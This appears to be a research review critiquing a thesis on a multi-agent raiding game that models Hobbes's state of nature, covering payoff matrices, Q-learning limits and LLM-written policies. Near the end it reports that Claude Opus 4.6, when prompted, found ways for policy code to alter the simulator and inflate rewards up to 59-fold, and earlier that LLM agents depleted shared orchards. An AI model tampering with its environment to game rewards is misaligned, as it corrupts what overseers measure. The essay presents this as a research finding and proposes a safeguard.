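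Economists have found the same reversal in models of war. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), a survey of the field, describes the usual result that patience widens the set of peaceful agreements in a repeated game. It also presents a two-period model in which the winner of a war in the first period has no rival in the second and so doesn't need to arm. In that model, the more the parties care about the future, the more destruction they will accept for the chance to win. If both periods matter equally and weapons are fairly effective (the parameter m, explained below, equals 1), both sides prefer war to a settlement as long as fighting destroys less than a fifth of what they are fighting over. A raider on Long's board can't eliminate a rival, but conquest is much like eliminating one if the victim is too hemmed in to take land back.

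### Several raiders and one victim

With more than two agents, the yes-or-no flag undermines the dilemma, because the victim loses L only once however many neighbours raid it between its turns. If n neighbours raid it, the group's total changes by nb − L, which is positive when n exceeds L/b. At Long's settings L/b is 2.5, so the group's total rises when three or more neighbours raid the same victim.

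The four agents could do better than peace by taking turns as the victim. In each round three of them would gain 10 and one would lose 25, an average gain of 1.25 points per agent. This breaks the third condition for a social dilemma in its many-player form, so zero raids is no longer the best result for the group. If each agent holds one quarter of the board, only two others can reach the victim's land, because the agent in the opposite corner shares no edge with it. That agent gains access as raids mix the holdings together.

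The flag also weakens retaliation. An agent that expects one neighbour to raid it every turn loses land but no additional points if a second neighbour retaliates, so it risks little by raiding its other neighbours.

If the program counted raids instead, the victim of three raids would lose 75 points and the group would lose 45. Retaliation would also be a stronger deterrent: if three neighbours all raided an aggressor on every turn, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 10/75, or about 0.13. A designer who prefers to keep the flag, perhaps because a counter adds states, can set L above 3b. With a bonus of 10, that means a penalty of more than 30, so that even a three-way raid reduces the group's total.

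### Raiding by degree

In the one-shot game, and in the war that follows a raid, each additional raid adds the same amount, b. If raiding on one turn in ten would benefit an agent, raiding on every turn would benefit it more, so the theory predicts that agents will raid either on every turn or never. Economists who study theft and war usually let people choose how much effort to put into fighting, and their models predict an intermediate amount.

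The best-known example comes from Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. Each contestant divides its effort between working the resources it holds and fighting to seize or defend them, with no authority above to stop it. Such models need a rule that turns fighting effort into success. A common one gives side 1 a chance of winning of

G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' efforts and m measures how decisive fighting is. If one side commits 30 units and the other 10, the stronger side wins with probability 75% when m = 1 and 90% when m = 2. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, as *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out, so doubling both leaves the odds unchanged.

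Garfinkel and Skaperdas use this rule in a model that they call guns versus butter. Each of two equal agents has E units of effort, spends G of them on weapons and the rest on production, and then fights for everything the two have produced. An extra unit of weapons raises an agent's chance of winning but shrinks the prize. When both agents choose the same G, the first effect is worth m/(4G) × 2(E − G) and the second costs one half, since the agent would have won half of the lost output anyway. Setting the two equal gives

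G = mE / (m + 1)

With m = 1 and 8 units each, both agents put 4 units into weapons, and each can expect 4 units of output instead of the 8 it would have under a secure peace. With m = 0.5, they put a third of their effort into weapons. Complete peace is never an equilibrium here, because an agent could win everything with a tiny effort against an unarmed neighbour.

Fighting is self-limiting in this model but not in Long's game. *Predatory equilibria* (Wittenberg, 2022) shows this with a similar model, in which agents also contest their joint output. If one agent only takes, the other's best reply is to put at least 1/(m + 1) of its resources into production, because if neither produces, there is no output to share. In Long's game, a raider takes 10 points from a fixed source that never runs out, so mutual raiding can continue forever without reducing the loot.

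Inequality also matters in these models. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if two equally productive agents start with 10 and 6 units and m = 1, both still spend 4 on weapons and both can expect 4 units of output. The poorer agent spends a larger share of its resources on weapons because it has less production to give up and more to take. In one of Wittenberg's examples, the poorer player stops producing once the other is more than five times as rich. Loot in the Civilization Game can't have a similar effect because the bonus is the same for rich and poor players.

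It would come closer if a raider forfeited its farm income for the turn. The gain from raiding a peaceful neighbour would then be b − f, so an agent with 4 squares would gain 6 points by raiding, one with 8 squares would gain 2, and one with 12 squares would lose 2. These figures leave out the value of the captured square, which might still make raiding worthwhile for a patient agent with many squares. For two agents with 8 squares each, the threshold for peace would fall from 0.4 to 2/25, or 0.08.

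The economists' models differ on what happens when fighting becomes very decisive. Hirshleifer concluded that a balance of farming and fighting lasts only if m is low enough and incomes stay above what the contestants need to survive. Otherwise the balance collapses, either into formless competition or into a hierarchy. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) puts the breaking point in Hirshleifer's model at a value of m above 1. It also finds that when the contestants are groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to someone else, the balance survives at high values of m, though it becomes easier to upset. Hirshleifer's model is the closer comparison for Long's agents, since each acts for itself.

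Defence is the other missing choice. In *Trade and Security, I*, people choose to be producers or predators, and producers can defend themselves. In some of the equilibria, defence deters all predation.

### Settings and predicted outcomes

The predictions below are for self-interested agents that can work out their best policy. "Peace possible" means that peace is an equilibrium, though mutual raiding usually is too. The predictions leave out land except where the table includes it.

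| Setting | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| b = 10, L = 25, a single encounter | Both raid, though both would prefer peace |
| b = 10, L = 25, victims never retaliate | Raiding at any discount factor |
| b = 10, L = 25, victims retaliate at once | Peace possible if γ is at least 0.4 |
| b = 20, L = 25, victims retaliate at once | Peace possible if γ is at least 0.8 |
| b = 25, L = 10, as in the caption | Constant raiding, which is also best for the group |
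| b = 10, L = 25, γ = 0.99, raids take land | Peace possible if a reprisal comes within 13 turns |
| The same, but an immediate reprisal returns no land | Raiding; peace possible only if γ is between 0.43 and 0.93 |
| Three raiders, one victim, yes-or-no flag | The group gains 5 points per round |
| Three raiders, one victim, raids counted | The group loses 45 points per round |
| Raiders forfeit farm income, 8 squares each, victims retaliate at once | Peace possible if γ is at least 0.08 |
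| Effort chosen by degree, m = 1, equal agents | Half of all effort goes into fighting |

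## Measuring which dilemma the finished game contains

Those predictions apply to agents that can work out their best policy, in encounters simple enough to calculate by hand. On the full board, agents cross borders by mistake, get boxed in and lose land unexpectedly, which changes the long-run rewards of farming and raiding. A designer can therefore write Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs into the rules and still end up with a different game.

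In SocialJax's Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, for example, players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two of them interact, their tokens determine their rewards from the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix. That matrix has both greed and fear. But when Guo and colleagues measured what trained agents earned in the game, they found mainly greed, meaning that agents earned more by defecting when enough of the others cooperated.

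### Filling in the matrix from play

For two players, Leibo and colleagues estimate the payoff matrix by running episodes of the game. They draw a policy for each player from the cooperative or the defecting set, run one episode and record what each player earns. They repeat this with new draws until the average payoffs for every pairing stabilize, and those averages are R, S, T and P.

In Gathering, most settings that produced a dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. The fear arose because two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never did. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings.

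Researchers have obtained the two sets of policies in several ways. Leibo and colleagues trained their peaceful Gathering players where apples were plentiful and their aggressive ones where apples were scarce. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators with a shared reward and defectors with individual rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed what the agents could do. In one apple-harvesting game, they made cooperators by stopping some agents from picking apples where few were left.

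The equivalent for a raiding game would be to remove border crossings from an agent's legal moves. This is easy to program, but the resulting farmer can never retaliate, so a raider loses nothing by attacking it. A patient raider loses heavily if the farmer does retaliate. The choice of peaceful policy can therefore determine whether the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

Retaliators are also hard to sort. Long's cut-offs are 5 and 15 invasions per hundred moves, but a retaliator hardly ever raids a peaceful neighbour and constantly raids an aggressive one, so it could land in either set depending on whom it played during the count. The simplest fix is to sort every policy by how it behaves against the same peaceful partner.

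The measure also has to track harm. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* describes agents that harvested apples and could zap each other out of play for 25 steps. After about 1,500 episodes of training, the agents zapped each other increasingly often, but the group's harvest recovered because fewer agents were picking at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. Classifying those policies by how often the agents zapped each other would have labelled the better outcome as defection. Counting raids is safer in a two-player Civilization Game, where each raid lowers the pair's combined score by 15 points.

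### More than two players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players because each player adds a dimension. Hughes and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots an agent's payoff against x, the number of other agents that cooperate. The curve C(x) shows what the agent earns if it cooperates, and D(x) shows what it earns if it defects.

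Suppose four agents hold four squares each, every raider picks one of the other three at random, the program counts every raid, and captured land is left out. With a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 25, the average payoffs for one round are:

| Other agents farming (x) | Farming, C(x) | Raiding, D(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | −4.3 | 5.7 |
| 1 | −12.7 | −2.7 |
| 0 | −21 | −11 |

The top row shows greed, since raiding three farmers pays more than joining them. The bottom row shows fear, since raiding also pays more when everyone else raids. Universal farming brings each agent 4 points and universal raiding −11, so this is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, the curves would cross, with farming ahead when most of the others farm. In Chicken they would cross the other way. (With only two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are simply R, S, T and P.)

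Hughes and colleagues require that universal cooperation beat both universal defection and being the lone cooperator, and that greed, fear or both be present. They leave out the two-player condition that rules out taking turns. With Long's yes-or-no flag, four agents can do better by taking turns as the victim than by staying at peace, yet the example above still meets all the Hughes conditions. A researcher should therefore also check which mix of policies gives the group its highest total.

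A single pair of curves can hide differences between players. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) draws separate curves for each type of player in games where some get more reward per apple or have a beam with a different reach, and finds that defecting yields more reward than cooperating for both types. A raiding game also needs separate curves once some agents hold much more land than others.

Sorting policies into two sets also loses information about how much each policy cooperates. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) adds a check that keeps this information by regressing payoffs on how much each player cooperates. In a dilemma, players who cooperate more should earn less than others, while groups that cooperate more should earn more. The study ran its checks on both the version for people and the version for simulated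 agents because their settings differed. The checks would likewise need repeating if the size of Long's board changed.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) propose another graded measure in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, based on how much of their rewards agents would have to share before self-interest and the group's interest coincided. We can work this out by hand for the one-shot raiding game. The raider gains b and the victim loses L, so raiding stops being worthwhile once the raider values the victim's points at b/L of its own. At Long's settings, b/L is 0.4, which two agents would reach if each gave the other 29% of its rewards. Guo and colleagues tried ratios in steps of 0.25 in SocialJax. A mining game needed a ratio of only 0.25, while an open apple orchard needed full sharing.

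### Long's matrix

Long accepts that only experiment can show which dilemma the Civilization Game contains. The defecting policies came from ordinary Q-learners and the cooperative ones from agents trained under a ruler, in both cases after 250,000 steps. Long then played them against each other for 100,000 steps and reported these payoffs:

| | Cooperative | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 0.459, 0.459 | 0.426, 0.446 |
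| **Defecting** | 0.446, 0.426 | 0.455, 0.455 |

Greed is 0.446 − 0.459 = −0.013 and fear is 0.455 − 0.426 = 0.029. The other conditions also hold, so the game is a Stag Hunt. Long repeated the matches 15 times, and two thirds of the runs were Stag Hunts. In the remaining third, greed was positive.

Even taken at face value, these payoffs form a Stag Hunt that favours cooperation much less than the theory predicts. An agent should cooperate only if it thinks its neighbour is at least 69% likely to do so, compared with the 0.7% calculated in the previous section for farmers who retaliate.

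Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by only 0.004, or less than 1%, which gives stronger reasons for doubt. Without that margin there is no dilemma, and it should be far larger. Two agents that share 16 squares together earn 800 points in a hundred moves without raids, and each raid takes 15 points off that total. At 5 raids per hundred moves they would earn 725 points, and at 15 raids they would earn 575, which is 21% less. Policies that really fell on opposite sides of Long's cut-offs should differ by at least that much. Perhaps they behaved differently in these matches from how they behaved when Long sorted them, or perhaps the payoffs measure something else.

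The size of the numbers points to the second possibility. Long describes each value as a discounted sum of rewards divided by 100,000. A peaceful agent that holds eight squares forever and moves every other step has a discounted total of about 402 points at γ = 0.99, which would be reported as 0.004. Even 40 points on every step, more than the rules allow, would give only 0.04. Undiscounted averages don't fit either, since the same agent would average 4 points per step. Dividing the discounted sum by 1,000 would give about 0.4, so Long may have used a different divisor from the one in the text.

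If that guess is right, the result is fragile. The first 300 steps account for about 95% of the weight in the sum, so the other 99,700 barely affect it. The margin between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is 4 points, less than one raid bonus. Greed is −13 points and fear is 29, each roughly the effect of one early raid.

The ruler is a further problem because it pays agents that defer to it and fines those that vote to defer when the vote fails. Long mentions "deferral bonuses" when explaining the matrix, which suggests that these payments were still in force during the matches. If so, two cooperative agents would both collect bonuses, which raises R and makes greed look smaller. A cooperative agent paired with a defector would tend to pay fines, which lowers S and makes fear look larger. Both effects push the matrix towards a Stag Hunt, but they come from the ruler's payments rather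 than from the incentives agents face without a government.

The 15 runs also add little support. Long attributes the differences between them to the random moves that the agents still made, so the runs are noisy measurements of one game. Averaging them and classifying the result once, as Leibo and colleagues did, would make more sense than classifying each run and taking the most common result. Even by that method, ten out of 15 is weak evidence, because a fair coin lands heads at least ten times in 15 tosses about 15% of the time.

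Long also claims that a large enough bonus would turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but leaves testing other bonuses to future work. A proper test would switch off the ruler's payments, retrain the agents at several bonuses between, say, 5 and 30, and count raids in the same matches used to measure the payoffs. Greed should turn positive at a bonus of about 25 if the peaceful agents retaliate at once, and should be positive at every bonus tested if they never retaliate.

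### What this means for readings of Hobbes

Long applies the matrix to a dispute among philosophers. Moehler argues that prudent people in Hobbes's state of nature face an assurance game, also called a Stag Hunt. Long says that Gauthier and Skyrms reach similar conclusions by considering the long run rather than a single encounter.

In an assurance game, a government only has to convince people that others will keep their agreements, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma it has to make raiding unprofitable.

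Hobbes's own ruler compels people by "the terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking their covenants. This sounds like a remedy for greed, because a penalty larger than T − R removes the temptation to raid a peaceful neighbour. It also fits the assurance reading, in which I can safely disarm because I know that the threat of punishment will hold my neighbour back. The two readings differ on whether a prudent person would also need to be threatened.

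Which dilemma the game contains depends largely on whether raiders can expect their victims to hit back. In Hobbes's account an invader may kill the victim, who then can't retaliate, so an invader who expects to win outright faces something close to a single encounter. In Long's game victims always survive, which favours the assurance reading from the start. Long's conclusion that the state of nature need not be an assurance game seems right, but Hobbes gave no numbers, and the conclusion rests more on the algebra than on the measured matrix.

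### Language models in fixed roles

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (October 2026) drew Schelling diagrams for two grid worlds by giving language models instructions instead of training agents. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and agents have to discover which tools work on which waste. In OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby, and agents have to discover what each colour and stage of ripeness is worth.

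GPT-6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, played all five agents. Cooperators and defectors received the same instructions, except that cooperators were told to care about the whole group and defectors only about their own score. No agent knew the others' roles. The researchers tested every mix from zero to five cooperators. For each mix, they used three different maps and sets of hidden rules, and ran five trials of up to 400 steps on each map. Both roles could take every action, whereas Hughes and colleagues created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean.

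In OpenHarvest, an agent earned more by defecting no matter how many of the others cooperated, so the game has both greed and fear, like a Prisoner's Dilemma. OpenCleanup has greed without fear, like Chicken. An agent earned more by exploiting four cleaners than by joining them, but a lone cleaner among defectors earned more than an agent in a group where nobody cleaned.

In the earlier SocialJax version of the orchard, by contrast, trained agents did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, which is the Stag Hunt pattern. The two versions differ in their rules, their players and how the researchers produced cooperators, so it isn't clear which difference removed the reward for joining a cooperative group. The way cooperators were produced may be the cause, because OpenSocialJax labels agents by their instructions rather than their measured behaviour. An agent told to cooperate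 may still strip a tree because it misjudges how apples grow back. In runs without assigned roles, teams of GPT-6-Luna emptied the orchard early in every trial.

Still, the diagrams fit what happened when five different models played together with no assigned roles. In OpenCleanup, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped cleaning. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, but the apples kept growing. In OpenHarvest, where fear is present, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as teams without Claude had. Even in an all-Claude team, almost every agent concluded, in the third trial or later, that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway.

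## Training the agents and seeing why they raid

Claude explains in its notes why it stopped holding back. Q-learners keep no notes, so a researcher has to work out from their scores and moves whether they learned to raid and why they raid.

Long began with four plain Q-learners on the 4 by 4 board. Each learned only from its own rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration setting of 0.1. Long ran three trials, added up the four agents' rewards in blocks of 2,500 steps, and compared the median with the score of four agents that moved at random. The learners scored barely higher than the random agents. They kept invading one another, and any improvement was sporadic and temporary.

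In a second set of runs, which lasted 250,000 steps, scores rose slowly and climbed above zero a few times. Some of the improvement may have come from voting, because agents in these runs could vote to defer to a ruler, and a successful vote stopped all raiding until the next vote. The first set is therefore a better test of Q-learning alone.

Long offers two explanations. The first is that raiding brings an immediate reward while its harms come later. The second is that an agent surrounded by other learners can't separate the effects of its own moves from the effects of theirs. A third possibility is that the agents had too little experience to learn much, and this fits the result better than greed does.

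### What greedy agents would have scored

We can turn a collective score into a rough rate of raiding. Suppose a share q of all moves are raids and raiders choose their victims at random. The average score per move is then

4 + 10q − 25 [1 − (1 − q/3)³]

The 4 is the average number of squares an agent holds, since four agents share 16 squares. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the three rivals has raided the agent since its last turn. The score is 4 with no raids, 0 when about 32% of moves are raids, and −3.6 when every move is a raid.

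Because the score falls all the way, agents that had learned to raid at every chance would do worse than random players. Long's learners did slightly better, which suggests that they raided slightly less often than chance would produce. (Agents that ganged up on one victim at a time would be an exception, since the yes-or-no flag charges the victim only once.)

Agents that move at random raid often on this board. If each agent holds one quarter of the board and is equally likely to be on any of the four squares in that quarter, about 29% of random moves cross a border, and the rate rises as the holdings mix. The agents therefore raid before they have learned anything, and they have to learn not to.

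### Counting the states

A Q-learner doesn't apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so the number of states matters a great deal. Long's formula gives 67,092,480 states, but it multiplies in two places where it should raise to a power.

| Part of the state | Long's formula | Full count |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the four agents | 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 | 43,680 |
| Owners of the other 12 squares | 4 × 12 = 48 | 4¹² = 16,777,216 |
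| Raid flags | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Whose turn it is | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 67,092,480 | about 4.7 × 10¹³ |

Each of the 12 unoccupied squares can independently belong to any of four agents, so there are 4¹² possible ownership arrangements. If squares can also be unclaimed, there are 5¹² = 244,140,625 arrangements, which gives an upper bound of about 6.8 × 10¹⁴ states in total.

A run of 250,000 steps can visit at most one in 188 million of the states in the table, or one in 2.7 billion with the fifth label. Some of these states can't arise in play, but even if only one in a million could, there would be nearly 200 reachable states for every training step. By Long's own figure, the run could cover less than 0.4% of the states.

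Each agent gets only a quarter of those steps, or 62,500 turns, and it has to visit a state at least twice to try both farming and raiding there. Long sets the entries to random initial values, so the highest-valued move in a new state is random. An agent that mostly meets new states will play almost at random, much as Long observed.

Two neighbours that keep to their own land might keep returning to the same few states and learn to stay peaceful in them without seeing the rest. But one stray raid changes the owner of a square and can lead them into states that neither has seen.

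### Two possible faults in the program

Two details of the thesis could produce the same poor result. The printed update rule uses the state one game step ahead, when the next agent is about to move. A plain learner updates its table only on its own turns, so its entries for that state would never change from their random starting values. If the program follows the printed rule, the agent never learns what happens after a raid, and the discount factor has no useful effect. Waiting until the agent's next turn and using the state it then faces would fix this.

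The other detail is the paper's reversed definition of epsilon. If the code has the same error, an epsilon of 0.1 would make nine in ten moves random. Long published the code, so anyone rebuilding the game can check both details.

### Separating the causes

The simplest control is a board small enough to learn. Two agents on a 3 by 3 board have 72 possible positions, 2⁷ ways to own the other seven squares, four combinations of flags and two options for whose turn it is, which makes 73,728 states. In 250,000 steps, each agent would get about 3.4 turns for every state in which it moves, barely enough to try each legal move once. A run a hundred times longer would give it about 340.

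On such a board, a researcher can freeze one trained agent's policy and calculate the best reply to it exactly. The comparison between that reply and what the other agent actually does separates the three causes:

| Result | Likely cause of the raiding |
|---|---|
| The best reply is to raid | Greed: raiding this neighbour pays |
| The best reply is peaceful, and the agent soon finds it once its neighbour is frozen | Unstable surroundings |
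| The best reply is peaceful, and the agent finds it only after a much longer run | Too little experience |

A researcher can also remove greed on the full board by giving every agent the group's total reward, as Guo and colleagues did to train their cooperators. For this test, the raiding game's program should count every raid, so that each one lowers the total. If agents with a shared reward still raided about as often as random players, greed would not be needed to explain Long's result. The test would give weaker evidence that greed was the cause, because a shared reward mixes in the effects of three other agents' moves and may be harder to learn from.

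There is some evidence that tabular learning can limit agents' performance even when the designer encourages cooperation. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) trained a tabular Q-learner for a ten-player version of Gathering, with hand-made features to simplify the state and extra rewards for cooperation. The group collected 0.77 apples per step, while a program that walked each player to the nearest apple and never attacked collected 1.29.

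Greed is easier to see in games with little to explore. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), 15 independent learners played a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of five, redrawn at random before every round. Without information about reputations, the agents consistently defected. The regrouping makes it hard to punish a particular agent, so the game stays close to a single encounter.

In the same study's apple-harvesting game, ten learners without reputations collected about 67 apples each early in training but only about 50 later, because they had become skilled enough to strip the trees. Long's flat, nearly random scores look like neither pattern.

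### Attacks in Gathering

Gathering, the apple-picking game, gives better evidence of learned aggression. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million steps, 160 times as long as Long's 250,000-step runs. Each agent had a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units and received the board as a small colour image. A network tends to give similar scenes similar values, so it can apply what it has learned to new but similar scenes. Long names this kind of learner, the deep Q-network, as the next step for the Civilization Game.

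Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when hits removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

A player choosing at random among its eight actions would fire on one step in eight, however scarce the apples. The learning algorithm was the same in every condition, so the differences in firing show that the agents were responding to what they could gain by attacking. Long used only one bonus and one penalty, so the same comparison can't be made for raiding.

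In Gathering, larger networks also made agents fire more, probably because aiming takes skill. In the Civilization Game, a weak learner is instead biased toward raiding, because its random steps are already raids. A more capable learner might therefore be more aggressive in Gathering and less aggressive in the Civilization Game, even if its motives were the same.

Each agent learned from a store of its recent moves. Agents with a store of a million moves fired less than agents with 100,000, so more experience had a different effect from a larger network. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience improves a player's dodging more than its aim. The larger store also contains older moves, made when the rival behaved differently, so the agents' experience differed in age as well as amount.

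### Learning to keep others out

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* studies twelve learning agents in a shared orchard. An eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. A single agent on a smaller map learned to harvest without destroying its supply, so the learning method could handle the basic task.

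Training with twelve agents went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, collected apples and learned not to use their beams, which brought no benefit while food was plentiful. In the second, they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard by about the middle of each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

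In the third phase, from about episode 1,500, fighting increased and the harvest recovered. Agents first used the beam to remove rivals and get at the last apples, and later did so when apples were less scarce. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used up their apples much sooner.

After 800 episodes, the group was peaceful and had plenty of food. After 1,400 it was greedy but not very violent, and after 4,000 it was violent and well fed. A researcher who stopped at any of these points could have described the group accurately but would not have seen a settled outcome of the rules.

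The incentives changed during training as well. After 500 episodes, replacing a beam user with a non-user lowered the returns of both kinds of agent. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, however many of the others used it, yet the group did best when seven of the twelve agents refrained. The value of attacking therefore changed measurably with how much the other agents had learned.

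The researchers also built maps with walled regions and gave every agent a beam. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer than the rest. Learning first gave no such advantage when regions had more entrances or the map had no walls.

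These agents held areas by force, which is not yet a norm of possession. But the results show that stable control of an area can depend on the map and on which agent happened to learn first. In Long's game, a defender can protect only the square it stands on, so the same learners might never hold an area.

### When a language model writes the policies

In 2026, Gallego also tried leaving the learning to a language model. The model writes a Python function that takes the full state of the game and an agent's number and returns that agent's action. All the agents run this function. The model then sees its code and the results, and revises the function three times.

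In ten-player Gathering, agents running the best functions, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, collected 4.59 apples per step, six times as many as the tabular Q-learner. Gallego compared giving the models only the average reward as feedback with also giving them measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. With the fuller feedback, the models wrote code that divided the map so that each agent collected the apples it could reach first and none attacked. With only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat rules that wasted moves.

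A second paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), added a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, to rewrite the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the policy-writing model received. In four-player Gathering, all four runs ended between 2.47 and 2.52 apples per step, after starting between 0.03 and 2.42.

These programs collect apples well. Gallego describes their restraint as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium", so it is not cooperation among self-interested agents.

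In the one-shot raiding game, if both agents run the same program, "farm" gives each of them 8 points and "raid" gives each of them −7, so an optimiser picks "farm". An agent with its own program could get 18 by raiding a farmer, but that can't happen when both agents take the same action. If the shared program gives the agents different roles, one can raid the other, but the optimiser compares their combined points, which are 16 under peace and 1 under a raid. It would pick peace however much the raider gained, as long as the victim lost more.

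Gallego's results for Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, show how far the group's total can diverge from an individual agent's interest. When the coding agent tried to raise the total, the programs made some agents clean all the time. With Gemini writing the policies, the group earned 3.20 points per step, but the worst-off agent averaged −211 per episode. It could have scored about zero by standing still, provided nobody fined it, so a self-interested agent would have stopped cleaning.

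When the goal was to raise the lowest individual score, the programs made agents take turns. The worst-off agent then earned 290, and the group's total hardly fell. This is much fairer, but an agent free to choose might still gain by skipping its turn.

Poor results don't show that agents are greedy either. Before the coding agent's changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for Gathering that collected only 0.03 apples per step because the code was bad. One program controlled all four players, and no player had interests of its own.

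To test whether cooperation is stable, a researcher could keep every agent's program fixed except one and have a language model rewrite that one to raise only its own agent's score. If the new program scores higher by raiding, the peace was not an equilibrium. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a systematic version in which a language model writes the best reply it can to a mixture of existing programs. The new program joins the pool, and the process repeats with a new equilibrium mixture.

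That work concentrates on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so peace cannot benefit both players. In a raiding game, the same procedure could end in mutual raiding, which is also an equilibrium.

Other studies give each program its own interests from the start. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents with different objectives write programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, a grid world in which a cooperative player takes only coins of its own colour. The agents can read each other's code and revise their own between rounds. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) turns models' written strategies into Python, enters them in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments and examines which strategies survive as higher-scoring ones become more common. Cooperative programs in both studies have to withstand programs that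 might exploit them.

Using copies of one model isn't joint optimisation if each copy decides for itself. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues queried every agent separately, showed it only its own surroundings and gave it no way to communicate. They tested eight models in teams of five copies, and every team eventually exhausted the shared orchard. The agents also had to discover hidden rules, so separate interests may not be the only reason they did worse than Gallego's programs.

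### Checks on a training result

Three runs are too few to describe a typical run. If the runs are independent, the range from the lowest to the highest of three contains the true median only 75% of the time. This rises to 97% with six runs and 99.8% with ten, the number Wu and Silva used. The four agents within a run don't count as separate runs, because they learned from each other. The spread can be large. In one of Gallego's settings for Gathering, scores ranged from 1.60 to 4.58 apples per step.

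Exploration needs checking both early and late in training. In Long's second set of runs, epsilon started at 0.9 and shrank by a factor of 0.9999 at each step, which puts it below 0.01 after about 45,000 steps. Each agent would make only about 2,250 random moves in the whole run, nearly all of them in the first fifth.

With a constant epsilon of 0.1, agents on a board divided into quarters would make about three accidental raids per hundred moves, even if they had all learned to stay at home. Long's limit for a cooperative policy is five per hundred. It is best to test trained agents with exploration off, then again with it on to see whether an accidental raid starts a war.

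Researchers should also train agents at several discount factors, including zero. An agent with γ = 0 ignores retaliation, so if agents with γ = 0.99 raid just as often, either their rivals don't retaliate or the agents aren't learning from it. Researchers should vary the learning rate too. At a rate of 0.5, one raid by a neighbour can lower the estimated value of the agent's previous move by about 12 points, more than the raid bonus, even if that move didn't provoke the raid.

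The common-pool orchard shows that rewards can't replace a count of raids, and other summary measures can also mislead. In one of Gallego's Cleanup comparisons, a different method of improving prompts produced a group in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. The group scored a perfect 1.00 for equality but lost 2.87 points per step.

Policies written as code may also be able to alter the game itself. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to do this, it found five, which raised rewards by up to 59 times while improving the social measures. The simulator should give each policy a read-only copy of the state and keep its own record of what happened.

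Long plotted invasions alongside the scores, but the printed formula samples the flags only once every four steps, so it misses any raid whose victim moves before the next sample. If all pairs of agents were equally likely to fight, it would miss more than a third of raids. It also counts several raids on one victim as one. A program can avoid both problems by logging each raid as it happens, along with the raider, the victim, whether the move was random or forced, and whether the victim had raided the raider first. Dividing the total number of raids by the number of turns gives a rate to compare with that of random players on the same board.

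## Adding a ruler that stops raids

When plain Q-learners kept raiding one another, Long gave them three additions modelled on Hobbes's account of how people leave the state of nature. The agents learned from one another's moves, they could vote to obey a ruler (Hobbes's "Sovereign"), and the ruler rewarded or penalized the voters. Long calls the combination Hobbesian Q-learning. With all three additions, raids fell to zero. But a successful vote also stopped every agent from moving, so raids would have ended even if the agents had learned nothing about raiding.

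### Learning from every move

With the first addition, all the agents correct their tables after every move, not just after their own. When agent m moves, each agent i makes the update

Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) + α [ r + γ max Qₘ(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward that agent m received, s′ is the next state, and sᵢ is the current state with agent i in m's place. To build sᵢ, the program swaps the two agents' positions and raid flags and makes it i's turn. Long compares this to empathy, because each agent learns what it would be like to make the other's move.

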